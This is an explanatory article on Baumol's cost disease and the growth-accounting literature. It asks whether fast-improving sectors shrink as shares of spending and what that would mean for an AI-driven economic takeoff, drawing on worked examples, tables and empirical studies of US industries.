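# Do the sectors with the fastest productivity growth shrink as shares of spending, and what would that mean for a technological takeoff?

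## How can a sector's share of spending limit its effect on growth?

A sector's contribution to economic growth is proportional to both the growth rate of its output and its share of total spending. Fast productivity growth makes a sector's products cheaper, so their share of spending can fall even while people buy far more of them. Some economists conclude from this that rapid progress in computing and artificial intelligence (AI) need not make the whole economy grow much faster.

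Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, describes the puzzle behind this view in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). A desktop computer now holds about 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, an increase of roughly 40 per cent a year. Yet US income per person still grows at about 2 per cent a year, as it has for 150 years.

In lecture slides with the same title, Jones allows that electricity, engines and semiconductors may have kept growth from slowing, so the steady 2 per cent does not prove that computers did little. Still, the record casts doubt on the assumption that an enormous improvement in one technology must enormously accelerate total output. Many forecasts of a takeoff, meaning a lasting acceleration of technology and output far beyond historical rates, rely on an assumption like this. The extreme case is explosive growth, in which the growth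 rate itself keeps rising. Forecasters often use that label for world output growing by more than about 30 per cent a year.

### From cheaper products to a smaller weight

The argument runs as follows.

1. Productivity rises faster in one sector than in the rest of the economy.
2. The sector's costs fall, and competition brings its prices down relative to other prices.
3. Buyers take more of its products, but the quantity rises by a smaller proportion than the price falls, so the sector's share of spending shrinks.
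4. Each sector's growth counts towards aggregate growth in proportion to its share of spending, so the fast sector's growth counts for less.
5. Aggregate growth drifts towards the growth rate of the sectors where productivity rises slowly.

Productivity in this literature usually means total factor productivity (TFP). TFP growth is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. A spending share is the money spent on a good or sector divided by all spending, at current prices. A sector's share of nominal GDP counts only the value the sector adds to the inputs it buys.

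Nominal output values goods at the prices of the time, while real output strips out price changes to track quantities. A sector can grow on one measure and shrink on the other. *Baumol's Cost Disease* (2021) describes a mild rise in manufacturing's real output alongside a fall in its share of GDP, because its goods became cheaper relative to services and other industries expanded faster.

The argument can fail at the step where the sector's spending share falls. Whether the share falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio in which people use two things when their relative price changes by one per cent. Suppose computers halve in price relative to everything else. If σ is 0.5, people buy about 41 per cent more computing relative to other things, and relative spending on it falls by about 29 per cent. If σ is 2, the relative quantity quadruples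 and relative spending doubles. If σ is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and spending shares don't change. Economists call pairs with σ below 1 complements and pairs with σ above 1 substitutes, and the argument holds only for complements. William Baumol's model of unbalanced growth, the usual source for the idea, assumes that condition or something close to it.

### The growth identity

The weighting of growth by spending shares comes from the way statisticians construct real GDP. As Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, explains, the growth rate of GDP at any moment is the average of the growth rates of all the quantities produced, with each good's share of spending as its weight. For sectors 1 to n,

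g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ,

where g is aggregate growth, each s is a spending share, each g with a number is that sector's real growth, and the shares add up to one. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, gives the simplest case: if a good accounts for 20 per cent of spending, a 1 per cent increase in its quantity adds 0.2 per cent to real consumption.

Suppose an economy has two sectors and labour is the only input. Productivity grows by 20 per cent a year in sector A and by 1 per cent a year in sector B. If each sector has half of spending, the economy grows by 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 1 = 10.5 per cent a year. If A has only 3 per cent of spending, the economy grows by 0.03 × 20 + 0.97 × 1, or about 1.6 per cent. Workers moving from A to B does not change these growth rates if everyone earns the same wage. Each sector's share of spending then equals its share of workers,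 so the output lost in A and the output gained in B have the same value at current prices.

An economy can move from the first state to the second even if productivity growth doesn't slow in either sector. A's relative price falls by about 16 per cent a year. If σ is 0.5, spending on A relative to B falls by about 8 per cent a year. Starting from equal shares, A's share of spending falls to 3 per cent after about 40 years. By then A produces about 90 times as much as at the start, with a small fraction of its original workforce, and aggregate growth has fallen from 10.5 to 1.6 per cent.

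A sector with a small share of spending can still matter for growth, because its contribution is its share multiplied by its growth rate. Fortune (2025) reported calculations by the Harvard economist Jason Furman showing that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4 per cent of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 per cent of GDP growth. That investment was growing very fast while the rest of the economy grew slowly. Furman thought that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, and other sectors might then have made up about half of that growth.

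For the example economy to grow explosively, at 30 per cent a year, with A fixed at 3 per cent of spending, A's output would have to grow by nearly 970 per cent a year. If A's share were falling, even that rate would soon be too low. A takeoff therefore requires either fast progress in sectors that make up a large share of spending, or growth in the fast sector that accelerates quickly enough to offset its falling share.

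### Hulten's theorem

The identity describes growth after the fact. To work out what a given improvement would add, economists use a result that Charles Hulten published in 1978. A small productivity gain in one sector raises total output by the size of the gain multiplied by the sector's sales relative to GDP. Mukoyama (2021), in *Hulten's Theorem*, writes it as

dTFP/TFP = Σ δᵢ (dAᵢ/Aᵢ),

where Aᵢ is the productivity of sector i and δᵢ, the Domar weight, is the value of what the sector produces divided by the value of all final goods. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) gives a worked case for a loss: a technology accounts for one fifth of spending, its productivity falls by 10 per cent, and total output falls by about one fiftieth.

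Sales appear in the rule because sectors supply one another. A steel mill that becomes 1 per cent more productive saves resources on every tonne it makes, including the tonnes used in cars. GDP counts that steel only as part of the car's value, while the mill's sales count it as well, so Domar weights can add up to more than one. If economists measure productivity by value added instead, the weights are shares of GDP and add up to one, as in the two-sector example.

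The theorem is a first-order rule: it uses the weights that held before the change, and a large change moves the weights. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extend it to large changes and show that elasticities of substitution and the links between producers then matter a great deal. A simple calculation gives an idea of how much. Let a sector start with share s of spending and become A times as productive, with one input that can move freely between sectors and a constant σ. Total output is then multiplied by

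(s·A^(σ−1) + 1 − s)^(1/(σ−1)),

or by A^s when σ is exactly 1. For a sector that starts with 2 per cent of spending, the results are these:

| σ | Output gain if the sector is 1% more productive | If twice as productive | If 100 million times as productive | Its spending share in that last case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 1.2% | 4% | almost nothing |
| 1 | 0.02% | 1.4% | 45% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 2.0% | about 2 million-fold | almost everything |

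Hulten's rule is enough to estimate how a 1 per cent improvement in a sector's productivity affects total output, because the elasticity of substitution, σ, makes no visible difference at that scale. But when the improvement is as large as computing's since the 1970s, the effect depends almost entirely on σ.

Timothy Taylor, managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, argues on his blog Conversable Economist (2026) that if AI made all software free, output would rise but growth would be nothing like infinite, because software is only about 2 per cent of the US economy. He also reports an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI takes over all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19 per cent. Both conclusions are right if software and cognitive work are complements to everything else. The 2 per cent share alone does not establish that software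 is a complement, since the same starting share in the table is compatible with gains of both 4 per cent and two million-fold.

Complementarity also makes losses worse. In the same calculation with σ at 0.5, if a sector with 2 per cent of spending lost nine tenths of its productivity, total output would fall by about 8 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent with σ at 1. When a sector has a small share of spending, a little more of its output would add little to the total, but the economy may still be unable to do without it.

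### Spending shares, income shares and shares of tasks

People on both sides of this debate use "share" for several quantities, including the spending share and the factor income share. A product's spending share is the fraction of buyers' total spending that goes to it. A factor income share is the fraction of income paid to one input into production, such as labour, all capital, or computers alone. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) report that capital received on average 35 per cent of income in the US private business sector between 1950 and 2023, and labour 65 per cent. Computers alone received a few per cent.

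The remaining quantity is the automated share of tasks, β, which is the fraction of tasks that capital performs instead of labour. Jones and Tonetti treat production as a long list of tasks, each of which a firm can give to people or machines. The tasks are complements, so output is limited by the scarcest ones, which economists call weak links. Because β does not weight tasks by price, it can rise for decades while capital's share of income barely changes. Automating another task raises capital's share of income, but better machines lower it by making the tasks they already do cheaper.

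For growth, the income share is the one that matters directly. In Jones and Tonetti's accounting,

TFP growth = baseline growth + s_K × (productivity growth of machines − productivity growth of people),

where s_K is capital's share of income and the baseline includes the growth in people's own productivity. They estimate the gap between machines and people at 3 percentage points a year or more. Imagine that machines do 60 per cent of all tasks but earn 35 per cent of income. A gap of 3 points then adds 1.05 points to annual TFP growth. Anyone who used the 60 per cent as the weight would get 1.8 points, which is too high by more than two thirds.

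The best-known low estimate of AI's effects is easy to misread in a similar way. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies a version of Hulten's theorem and multiplies the fraction of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on each. The working paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, estimates that AI would raise TFP by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. As the critical essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* explains, the "fraction" is the share of GDP that comes from the affected tasks. If AI could do half of all tasks by number, but those tasks made up 5 per cent of GDP, a cost saving of 30 per cent would raise TFP by about 1.5 per cent. Using the number of tasks instead of their share of GDP would wrongly give 15 per cent. We therefore can't infer much about growth from the percentage of tasks AI can perform unless we also know what those tasks cost.

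### Who uses the argument, and who disputes it

The economist Tyler Cowen makes this argument most directly in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025). He writes that less productive sectors tend to become a larger part of the economy, and that more efficient AI will strengthen this trend. He adds that much of US GDP is already in government or subsidised sectors that will be slow to adopt AI. He expects AI to add half a percentage point a year to growth, but calls the number "very much a guess". In a talk presented in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he gives the same estimate, with growth rising from about 2 to about 2.5 per cent. He does not calculate the half point from spending shares, and his case rests as much on slow adoption and human bottlenecks, such as drug approval, as on those shares.

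Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth, but he argues that weak links will make the acceleration slow. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), accepts much of his reasoning but rejects the timing. Growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, while the blogger expects earlier automation to raise it to at least 30 per cent by then. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how tightly each side thinks production bottlenecks bind.

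Other critics dispute different steps. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that multiplying a share by a cost saving leaves out AI's effect on research and development, which could raise productivity growth in every sector at once. Trammell, a researcher at Epoch AI, accepts the growth identity but doubts that the resulting GDP figures would reflect a great acceleration in what people can produce. Coey (2025) questions whether σ will stay at its current value, since a large productivity gap between two sectors gives people a strong incentive to find ways to substitute the cheap product for the expensive one. He concedes that code is unlikely ever to replace a house, but expects such substitution to become possible in more sectors than people tend to assume.

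## Why can faster productivity growth shrink a sector's share?

The model behind the shrinking-share argument comes from Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), a paper on why American cities kept running short of money. Cities spend most of their budgets on services such as schools, police and hospitals. Baumol thought these services would keep getting more expensive relative to manufactured goods, however well a city was run.

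Baumol attributed the difference in productivity growth to the role labour plays in each kind of work. Someone who buys an air conditioner doesn't care how many hours went into making it, so the manufacturer can cut those hours year after year. In teaching or live music, the hours are much of what the customer pays for. A half-hour horn quintet takes its five players two and a half person-hours to perform, and an audience would object if they tried to do it in less. Economists now call activities like manufacturing progressive and those like teaching and live music stagnant. Baumol acknowledged that the difference is one of degree, since jet travel made visiting lecturers more productive and the mass media created close substitutes for live performance.

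### Baumol's two-sector economy

Suppose output per hour grows at a constant rate r in sector A, the progressive sector, and doesn't grow in sector B, the stagnant one. Labour is the only input, and workers earn the same wage in both sectors. Baumol derived four results, which rest on different assumptions about demand.

1. B's products become dearer relative to A's, at the rate r and without limit. An hour of work costs the same in both sectors, but in A it produces more every year. This result needs no assumption about demand.
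2. If buyers always divide their spending between A and B in the same proportions, B's output falls towards zero relative to A's. This is the case in which σ, the elasticity of substitution, equals 1.
3. If the ratio of the two outputs stays fixed, workers move from A to B until almost everyone works in B.
4. If that ratio stays fixed, the growth rate of the whole economy also falls towards B's rate of productivity growth, which is zero.

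In the second result, B's output may shrink only relative to A's. If buyers keep dividing their spending between A and B in the same proportions, no workers move, so B produces as much as before while A's output grows. B's output falls in absolute terms only if buyers respond more strongly to its rising price. Baumol thought this had happened with hand-made furniture, fine pottery and large stately houses, which survived only in luxury markets or had almost disappeared.

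The last two results describe services that people keep buying despite the price. Baumol gave three possible reasons for a fixed output ratio: government subsidies, demand that responds little to price, or demand that rises strongly with income. He put higher education in this group. In this case, the economy grows at the rate

r / (1 + K·e^(rt)),

where t is the number of years and K is the number of workers in B for each worker in A at the start. If r is 2 per cent and the workforce starts evenly divided, growth falls from 1 per cent a year to about 0.24 per cent after a century. A and B grow at the same rate throughout, so this slowdown doesn't depend on how statisticians weight the two outputs.

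In an example from *Baumol's Cost Disease*, people want one hour of yoga with every head of lettuce. Each takes an hour of work to provide, and 20 hours of work are available, so people consume ten of each. If lettuce growers become twice as productive, people can have 13.3 of each, but only if some growers become yoga teachers. A second doubling of productivity raises consumption to 16 of each, and a third to 17.8. The gains shrink from 33 to 20 to 11 per cent. No improvement in lettuce growing can raise consumption above 20 of each, because 20 hours of yoga would take all the available work.

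When productivity grows faster in some sectors than in others but all pay the same wage, costs rise in the stagnant sectors relative to the rest. People often call this Baumol's cost disease. It slows overall growth only if people also keep buying the stagnant sectors' products in roughly the same proportions as before.

### The rule for spending shares

Baumol worked out the special cases of constant spending proportions and constant output proportions. A general rule covers both and takes three steps to derive.

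With labour as the only input and competition between firms, a product's price equals the wage divided by output per hour. The wage is the same in both sectors and cancels out, so relative prices are the inverse of relative productivities:

price of A / price of B = productivity of B / productivity of A.

If σ is constant, then by definition a 1 per cent fall in A's relative price raises the quantity of A relative to B by σ per cent. Relative spending is relative price multiplied by relative quantity, so it changes by σ − 1 per cent. A's relative price falls at the rate at which its productivity outpaces B's, which gives

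growth of spending on A relative to B = (σ − 1) × (productivity growth in A − productivity growth in B).

Baumol's fixed output ratio is the case where σ is zero. Relative spending on A then falls as fast as its relative price.

The table extends the earlier example to four values of σ. Sectors A and B start with equal shares of spending, and productivity grows by 20 per cent a year in A and 1 per cent in B, a gap of 19 percentage points. All rates are continuous.

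| σ | A's share of spending after 20 years | After 40 years | Aggregate growth at the start | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.05% | 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 2% | 10.5% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 98% | over 99.9% | 10.5% | 19.6% | 20.0% |

(The earlier result of 3 per cent after 40 years came from annual compounding.)

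All four economies have the same technology and the same initial growth rate. After 40 years, the economy with σ = 2 is growing 14 times as fast as the one with σ = 0.5. Its stagnant sector has lost nearly all its workers, and B's output has fallen by more than 99 per cent. When σ = 0.5, B's output nearly triples.

With σ at 0.5, A's progress still makes people much better off. Total output, weighted by current spending shares, rises 5.7-fold in 40 years, compared with 1.5-fold if productivity in both sectors had grown at B's rate of 1 per cent. But almost all of the extra gain comes early. Even if A's products became free, output could never be more than four times what it would have been with both sectors growing at B's rate. Soft Machines' *A toy model of Baumol's cost disease* similarly concludes that exponential progress in one part of the economy boosts the whole temporarily but doesn't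 make it grow exponentially.

### Adding capital and more sectors

Baumol left out capital, such as machines and buildings. In *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth* (2004, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2007), Ngai and Pissarides put the share rule into a standard growth model that includes it. Their economy has any number of consumer goods and a manufacturing sector that also makes the capital. All sectors use the same production function and differ only in how fast their TFP grows. The rule still holds: between any two consumer goods, relative employment and relative spending both change at σ − 1 times the gap in TFP growth.

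With more than two sectors, a sector's share can rise and then fall. When σ is below 1, a sector gains share as long as its productivity grows more slowly than the spending-weighted average. That average falls as spending moves to slower sectors. A sector with intermediate productivity growth therefore gains share from faster sectors at first, then shrinks once the average has dropped below its own rate. Ngai and Pissarides think this can explain the long rise and fall of manufacturing employment.

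Average productivity growth falls each year by (1 − σ) times the variance of productivity growth across sectors, weighted by spending shares. In the example with σ at 0.5, the drop is 0.45 percentage points in the first year. If the standard deviation of productivity growth across sectors were only 1 point, the drop would be 0.005 points a year, or half a point in a century. The variance rises with the square of the gap between sectors' growth rates, so a Baumol slowdown that was barely visible in the past could be rapid if AI made some large sectors improve much faster than others.

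In Ngai and Pissarides's model, aggregate growth stays constant even as the workers who make consumer goods all gradually move towards the sector with the slowest productivity growth, which seems to contradict Baumol. They attribute the difference to capital. A constant fraction of the workforce makes capital goods, so productivity growth in that sector keeps raising investment. If TFP in the capital goods sector grows by 2 per cent a year and capital receives a third of income, capital per worker grows by 3 per cent a year indefinitely. Growth is exactly constant only under a particular assumption about how households save, but without it the growth rate changes very little.

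The contradiction comes mostly from the choice of units. Ngai and Pissarides measure total output in manufactured goods, and a given amount of services is worth more manufactured goods over time. *Quantity Measurement, Balanced Growth, and Welfare in Multi–Sector Growth Models* (Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi, 2019) compares this method with the Fisher index, the kind of average over all goods and services that official statisticians use for real GDP. It shows that when spending shifts from goods to services, growth can be constant in units of investment goods but slow on the Fisher index. In US data since the Second World War, growth measured in investment goods averaged 1.03 percentage points a year more than growth on the Fisher index and had no downward trend, while growth on the Fisher index slowed. We should therefore expect Baumol's slowdown to appear in the official GDP of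 a Ngai–Pissarides economy.

Productivity growth doesn't have to fall all the way to the stagnant sector's rate. In another model by the same three economists, the stagnant industries never come to dominate the economy, so future declines in productivity growth are no larger than past ones.

Whether a fast-improving sector shrinks also depends on how broadly one defines it. Ngai and Pissarides find it reasonable to assume that σ is below 1 between broad groups such as goods and services, but they note that it can exceed 1 between narrow ones. Word processors improved much faster than typewriters and replaced them, so labour within the market for writing equipment moved towards the faster-improving product. A fast-improving technology can thus take over its market even while that market shrinks as a share of spending. The same question arises within investment, where firms divide their budgets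 among different kinds of equipment.

### Richer people buy a different mix

As people get richer, they spend a smaller share of their budget on food and usually a larger share on travel, schooling and medical care. The share rule leaves this out, because it assumes that people with twice the income buy twice as much of everything. Economists measure the effect with the income elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases of a product rise when income rises by 1 per cent and prices stay the same. Ngai and Pissarides acknowledge differences in income elasticity as a rival explanation of structural change, the long-run movement of spending and employment between sectors. These differences can cause structural change even when productivity grows equally fast in every sector. Models by Timo Boppart, and by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, combine them with differences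 in productivity growth.

*Baumol's Cost Disease* explains the growth of services mainly by income elasticity. Suppose a reform let everyone in a country get the same health care for $5,000 a year less. People might spend some of the savings on cars or appliances, but much would probably go to better schools, holidays, childcare and further medical treatment, so services' share of spending might hardly fall.

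To include this effect, the share rule needs a second term. As an approximation,

growth of spending on A relative to B = (σ − 1) × productivity gap + η × growth of real income,

where η is A's income elasticity minus B's. A falling share no longer proves that σ is below 1. Imagine a small sector whose productivity grows 3 points a year faster than the rest of the economy's, while real income grows by 2 per cent a year. Spending on its products falls by 1.5 per cent a year relative to everything else. At least three explanations fit:

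| σ | η | Price effect | Income effect | Observed change in relative spending | Change if the productivity gap widened to 19 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −1.5% | 0 | −1.5% | about −9.5% |
| 1 | −0.75 | 0 | −1.5% | −1.5% | about −1.5% |
| 1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5% | −3% | −1.5% | about +6.5% |

(All changes are per year. The last column assumes that the sector is so small that total income still grows by about 2 per cent.)

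The sector's past prices, quantities and spending fit all three explanations equally well, but the explanations imply opposite forecasts for a technological leap. If σ is 0.5, much faster progress makes the share collapse. If σ is 1.5, the sector's products were always good substitutes for other things, and the share fell only because people wanted relatively less of them as they grew richer. In that case, a large enough fall in prices would reverse the decline.

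For the same reason, one piece of evidence that Ngai and Pissarides cite is weaker than it looks. Earlier research found that the division of consumption between goods and services changes much less in real terms than in money terms. Ngai and Pissarides take this as a sign of a low σ, since people who treat two things as complements keep buying them in similar proportions. But proportions can also stay similar when people are willing to substitute goods for expensive services, if rising incomes shift their purchases back towards services by about as much. A better test compares richer and poorer buyers who face the same prices, so that differences in what they buy can be attributed to income rather than prices. Estimates of σ from sector data are informative only if they separate the effects of income and prices in this or a similar way.

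Baumol's slowdown requires the ratio of outputs to stay fixed, and he accepted that this could happen either because demand responds weakly to price or because it responds strongly to income. Either is enough to move workers into stagnant services, but only a weak response to price implies that buyers will spend relatively less on a product the faster it improves.

### Stagnant industries that sell to other firms

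In Baumol's model, households buy everything the stagnant sector produces. But finance and business services, which expanded especially fast in rich countries after 1950, sell much of their output to other firms. *Must the growth rate decline?* (Oulton 1999) shows that the expansion of such an industry can raise aggregate productivity growth, even if its own productivity grows slowly.

Oulton compares two economies, one that produces cars and haircuts and one that produces cars and business services. Suppose that in both of them TFP grows by 3 per cent a year in car making and 0.5 per cent in the other industry, and that the other industry's share of workers rises from 10 to 40 per cent. In the haircut economy, aggregate growth falls from 2.75 to 2 per cent, just as Baumol would predict. In the other economy, households buy only cars, and business services are an input into making them. Growth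 there is

3 + (share of workers in business services × 0.5),

so it rises from 3.05 to 3.2 per cent.

The two economies differ because better car-making technology raises the output from all the inputs car makers use, including the services they buy. An engineer who leaves the car company for a consultancy that serves it still contributes to car output, so the economy keeps the full 3 per cent. The consultancy's slow improvement adds to this, and adds more as the consultancy grows.

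This is consistent with the rule that aggregate growth is a weighted average of sector growth rates. The rule holds if one measures productivity by value added, and by that measure the car makers' rate rises. When they buy in more services, their own value added becomes a smaller part of the price of a car, so the same technical improvement is larger in proportion to it. In the example, their productivity growth by value added rises from 3.3 to 5 per cent, which more than makes up for their smaller weight.

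Whether workers move into business services depends on the same share rule, applied to car makers' budgets. As productivity in business services rises, these services get cheaper relative to labour. Car makers spend a growing share of their budgets on them only if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the services and the car makers' own labour is above 1. The shift raises aggregate growth only if TFP in business services is also growing, at least slightly.

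The effect in British data was small. Oulton calculates that the shift towards financial and business services contributed about 0.08 percentage points of the 0.94 per cent annual TFP growth between 1973 and 1995. For the United States, the sign of the effect is uncertain because one set of estimates shows TFP falling in finance, insurance and real estate between 1977 and 1991, though Oulton suspects that statisticians underestimated their output. Hartwig (2013) writes that a later paper, Sasaki (2007), vindicated Baumol's result against Oulton's objection.

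Oulton's argument also gives little reason to expect a takeoff. If every worker in the example moved into business services, growth would rise towards 3.5 per cent but no higher. A large stagnant sector that supplies other firms need not slow growth, but it adds no more than its own slow productivity growth.

### Products that are only partly fast-improving

The other qualification is that a progressive sector may not keep improving quickly. Baumol, Blackman and Wolff (1985), in *Unbalanced Growth Revisited*, introduced the idea of asymptotic stagnancy, which applies to products that combine a fast-improving component with a stagnant one. Computing, for example, needs both hardware and people to write the programs. If users need the two in fixed proportions, programming makes up a growing share of the total cost as hardware gets cheaper. Computing as a whole then improves more and more slowly,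 even though hardware improves as fast as ever.

Suppose hardware initially makes up 90 per cent of the cost of a computing service, its productivity grows by 20 per cent a year, and programmers' productivity doesn't grow. The service's overall productivity grows by 18 per cent a year at first. After ten years, hardware is 55 per cent of the cost and overall growth is 11 per cent a year. After 20 years, hardware's share is 14 per cent and overall growth is 2.8 per cent, and after 30 years they are about 2 per cent and 0.4 per cent.

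This means computing's share of spending shrinks for about 26 years and then rises, if productivity in the rest of the economy grows by 1 per cent a year and σ between computing and everything else is below 1. The share starts to rise when computing begins improving more slowly than the rest of the economy. Computing is then the stagnant sector, and its growing share slows the economy's growth. So a rising share of spending on computing doesn't by itself show that fast progress is about to reach the whole economy, since most of the money may be going to the component that has stopped improving.

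The result depends on fixed proportions between the components, just as Baumol's slowdown depends on fixed proportions between sectors. If programmers can use cheap hardware to save time, or if software can do part of their work, the stagnant component takes longer to dominate the cost, or never dominates it if there is enough substitution.

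## Have fast-improving sectors lost share in the historical record?

Farming is the clearest case of a fast-improving sector whose share of the economy shrank. According to the US Department of Agriculture, farms produced about 7 per cent of American GDP in 1945 and employed about 16 per cent of the workforce. By the early 2000s they produced less than 1 per cent of GDP and employed about 2 per cent of workers. Yet farm output nearly tripled between 1948 and 2021.

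Manufacturing's share fell later and less steeply. These are approximate US figures for both sectors, and for all goods, a category that also includes construction, mining and utilities:

| Sector | Share of nominal GDP | Share of employment | Real output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, since the late 1940s | from 7% to under 1% | from 16% to under 2% | nearly tripled |
| Manufacturing, since the early 1950s | from over 25% to about 10% | from a third of non-farm jobs to 8% | rose more than fivefold |
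| All goods, since 1950 | from 40% to 20% | from 40% to 20% | rose at least fourfold |

*Why Are the Prices So Damn High?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2019) reports that services grew from about 60 to about 80 per cent of the US economy between 1950 and 2018, and the shares for all goods are the remainder. The output figure is a rough calculation from productivity and employment. *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease* (Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi, 2022) puts labour productivity growth in goods at 2.05 per cent a year, which makes each worker about four times as productive after 68 years. The share of workers who made goods halved, but the American workforce more than doubled, so at least as many people made goods in 2018 as in 1950.

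Falling prices explain more of manufacturing's decline than of farming's. Farm output nearly tripled while US real GDP grew about ninefold, so farming's share fell in quantity as well as in dollars. People don't eat much more as they get richer, so farming's share would have fallen even if food had never become cheaper. Manufacturing output grew roughly in line with real GDP, so most of the fall in its share came from prices, though computers and electronics account for much of the recent growth in quantity. Imports also reduced manufacturing's share of GDP. When Americans buy a foreign washing machine instead of a domestic one, manufacturing's share of GDP falls but its share of their spending doesn't.

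### Tests across American industries

Two or three large sectors can't establish a general pattern. Nordhaus looked for one in data on US industries from 1948 to 2001 (*Baumol's Diseases*, 2006; final version 2008). He ran regressions to estimate how growth in an industry's prices, output and employment varies with its productivity growth, and compared the results with Baumol's model.

| Growth of | Baumol's prediction for industries with faster productivity growth | Nordhaus's result |
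|---|---|---|
| Prices | slower | about 1 point slower for each extra point of productivity growth |
| Real output | no different | about 0.75 points faster |
| Nominal output | slower | slightly slower |
| Hours and employment | slower | slower outside manufacturing |

The price result implies that producers passed almost all their productivity gains on to buyers instead of keeping them as higher wages or profits. Helland and Tabarrok later repeated this test on 139 US industries, including many services, between 1987 and 2016, and also found that prices rose least where productivity grew most. They tested only prices, so their result doesn't show whether people spend relatively less on fast-improving products.

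The result for real output contradicts Baumol's assumption that people buy progressive and stagnant products in fixed proportions. Buyers bought more when prices fell, but not enough for nominal output to grow as fast as in industries with slower productivity growth. Adding Nordhaus's estimates for price and real output, −1 and +0.75, gives −0.25, so nominal output should grow about a quarter of a point more slowly in an industry whose productivity grows one point faster. His direct estimates for nominal output are also negative, but weak. Hennessy, Lawless and O'Connor, in *Productivity growth in Europe*, judge the effect too small to amount to a major shift in the structure of the economy.

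Under the share rule, the coefficient for nominal output equals σ − 1 if differences in income elasticity play no part. A coefficient of −0.25 then implies a σ of 0.75. At that value, an industry whose productivity grows 3 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the economy's loses half its share in about 90 years.

The exact value of σ matters a great deal when the productivity gap is larger. In the earlier two-sector example, where the gap is 19 points, a σ of 0.75 leaves the fast sector with 13 per cent of spending after 40 years and the economy growing by 3.5 per cent a year. With a σ of 0.9, it would be growing by about 7 per cent. We can't tell from a weakly negative estimate for nominal output whether 0.75 or 0.9 is closer to the truth.

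Errors in official price indexes also make some of these results look stronger than they are. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing the money an industry earns by a price index. Suppose the index for hospitals misses improvements in treatment and so overstates inflation by one percentage point a year. Measured output and productivity then grow a point too slowly. If industries differed only in the size of such errors, a regression would still show prices falling one for one with productivity.

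Nominal output doesn't have this problem, because measuring it doesn't require a price index. But errors in measured productivity tend to push the coefficient for nominal output towards zero, so the true relation may be somewhat stronger than in Nordhaus's direct estimates.

Mismeasurement is unlikely to explain the whole price pattern. Helland and Tabarrok find that the ratio of labour productivity in manufacturing to that in health, education and government services grew sixfold from 1950 to 2010. For mismeasurement to explain all of that growth, statisticians would have had to underestimate productivity growth in these services, relative to manufacturing, by about 3 percentage points a year for 60 years.

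### How much did the shift slow American growth?

To measure the effect on the whole economy, Nordhaus (2002) split aggregate productivity growth into parts. The pure productivity effect is the growth that would have occurred if every industry had kept its share of nominal output from a base year. The Baumol effect is the amount that changes in those shares add or subtract. (A remaining term reflects labour and capital moving between industries whose shares of inputs and output differ.)

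In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus put the loss from changing shares at slightly more than half a percentage point a year. (Hennessy and colleagues give this figure correctly in their introduction, but as 0.05 points in two later passages.) Duernecker and colleagues found a smaller effect with data on 63 industries from 1949 to 2019. They held each industry's share at its 1948–52 average and calculated how fast TFP would then have grown:

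| Period | Actual TFP growth per year | With 1948–52 shares | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949–59 | 1.00% | 1.08% | 0.09 |
| 1959–69 | 1.10% | 1.30% | 0.21 |
| 1969–79 | 0.35% | 0.53% | 0.17 |
| 1979–89 | 0.28% | 0.76% | 0.48 |
| 1989–99 | 0.50% | 0.84% | 0.34 |
| 1999–2009 | 0.25% | 0.51% | 0.26 |
| 2009–19 | 0.48% | 0.61% | 0.13 |
| Whole period | 0.57% | 0.81% | 0.24 |

Without the shift, TFP would have been 18 per cent higher in 2019. The average loss for labour productivity was smaller, at 0.16 points a year, partly because many industries with slow TFP growth added capital per worker faster than average.

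The two sets of estimates disagree less than they seem to. Both start from growth under the initial shares, but Nordhaus compared it with growth under the final shares, while Duernecker and colleagues compared it with actual growth. If shares change steadily, actual growth lies about halfway between growth under the initial shares and growth under the final shares. Nordhaus's estimate of half a point would then mean an average loss of about a quarter of a point, almost exactly what Duernecker and colleagues found. The estimates still differ in other ways, including the periods they cover and the adjustment Duernecker and colleagues make for workers' skills. Nordhaus's own estimates ranged from 0.27 to 0.89 points, depending on the method.

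A quarter of a point is a lot when TFP grows by little more than half a per cent a year. An earlier version of the same research, *Structural Change within the Service Sector and the Future of Baumol's Disease* (Valentinyi, Herrendorf and Duernecker, 2017), compares 1947–67 with 1996–2016. Labour productivity growth fell from 2.31 to 1.06 per cent a year, and the shift between industries accounted for 0.39 points, or about a third, of that 1.25-point fall.

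Americans chose to spend more of their rising incomes on services, so none of this means they would have been better off with the old shares. Helland and Tabarrok quote the economist Dietz Vollrath, who calls the result "optimal stagnation".

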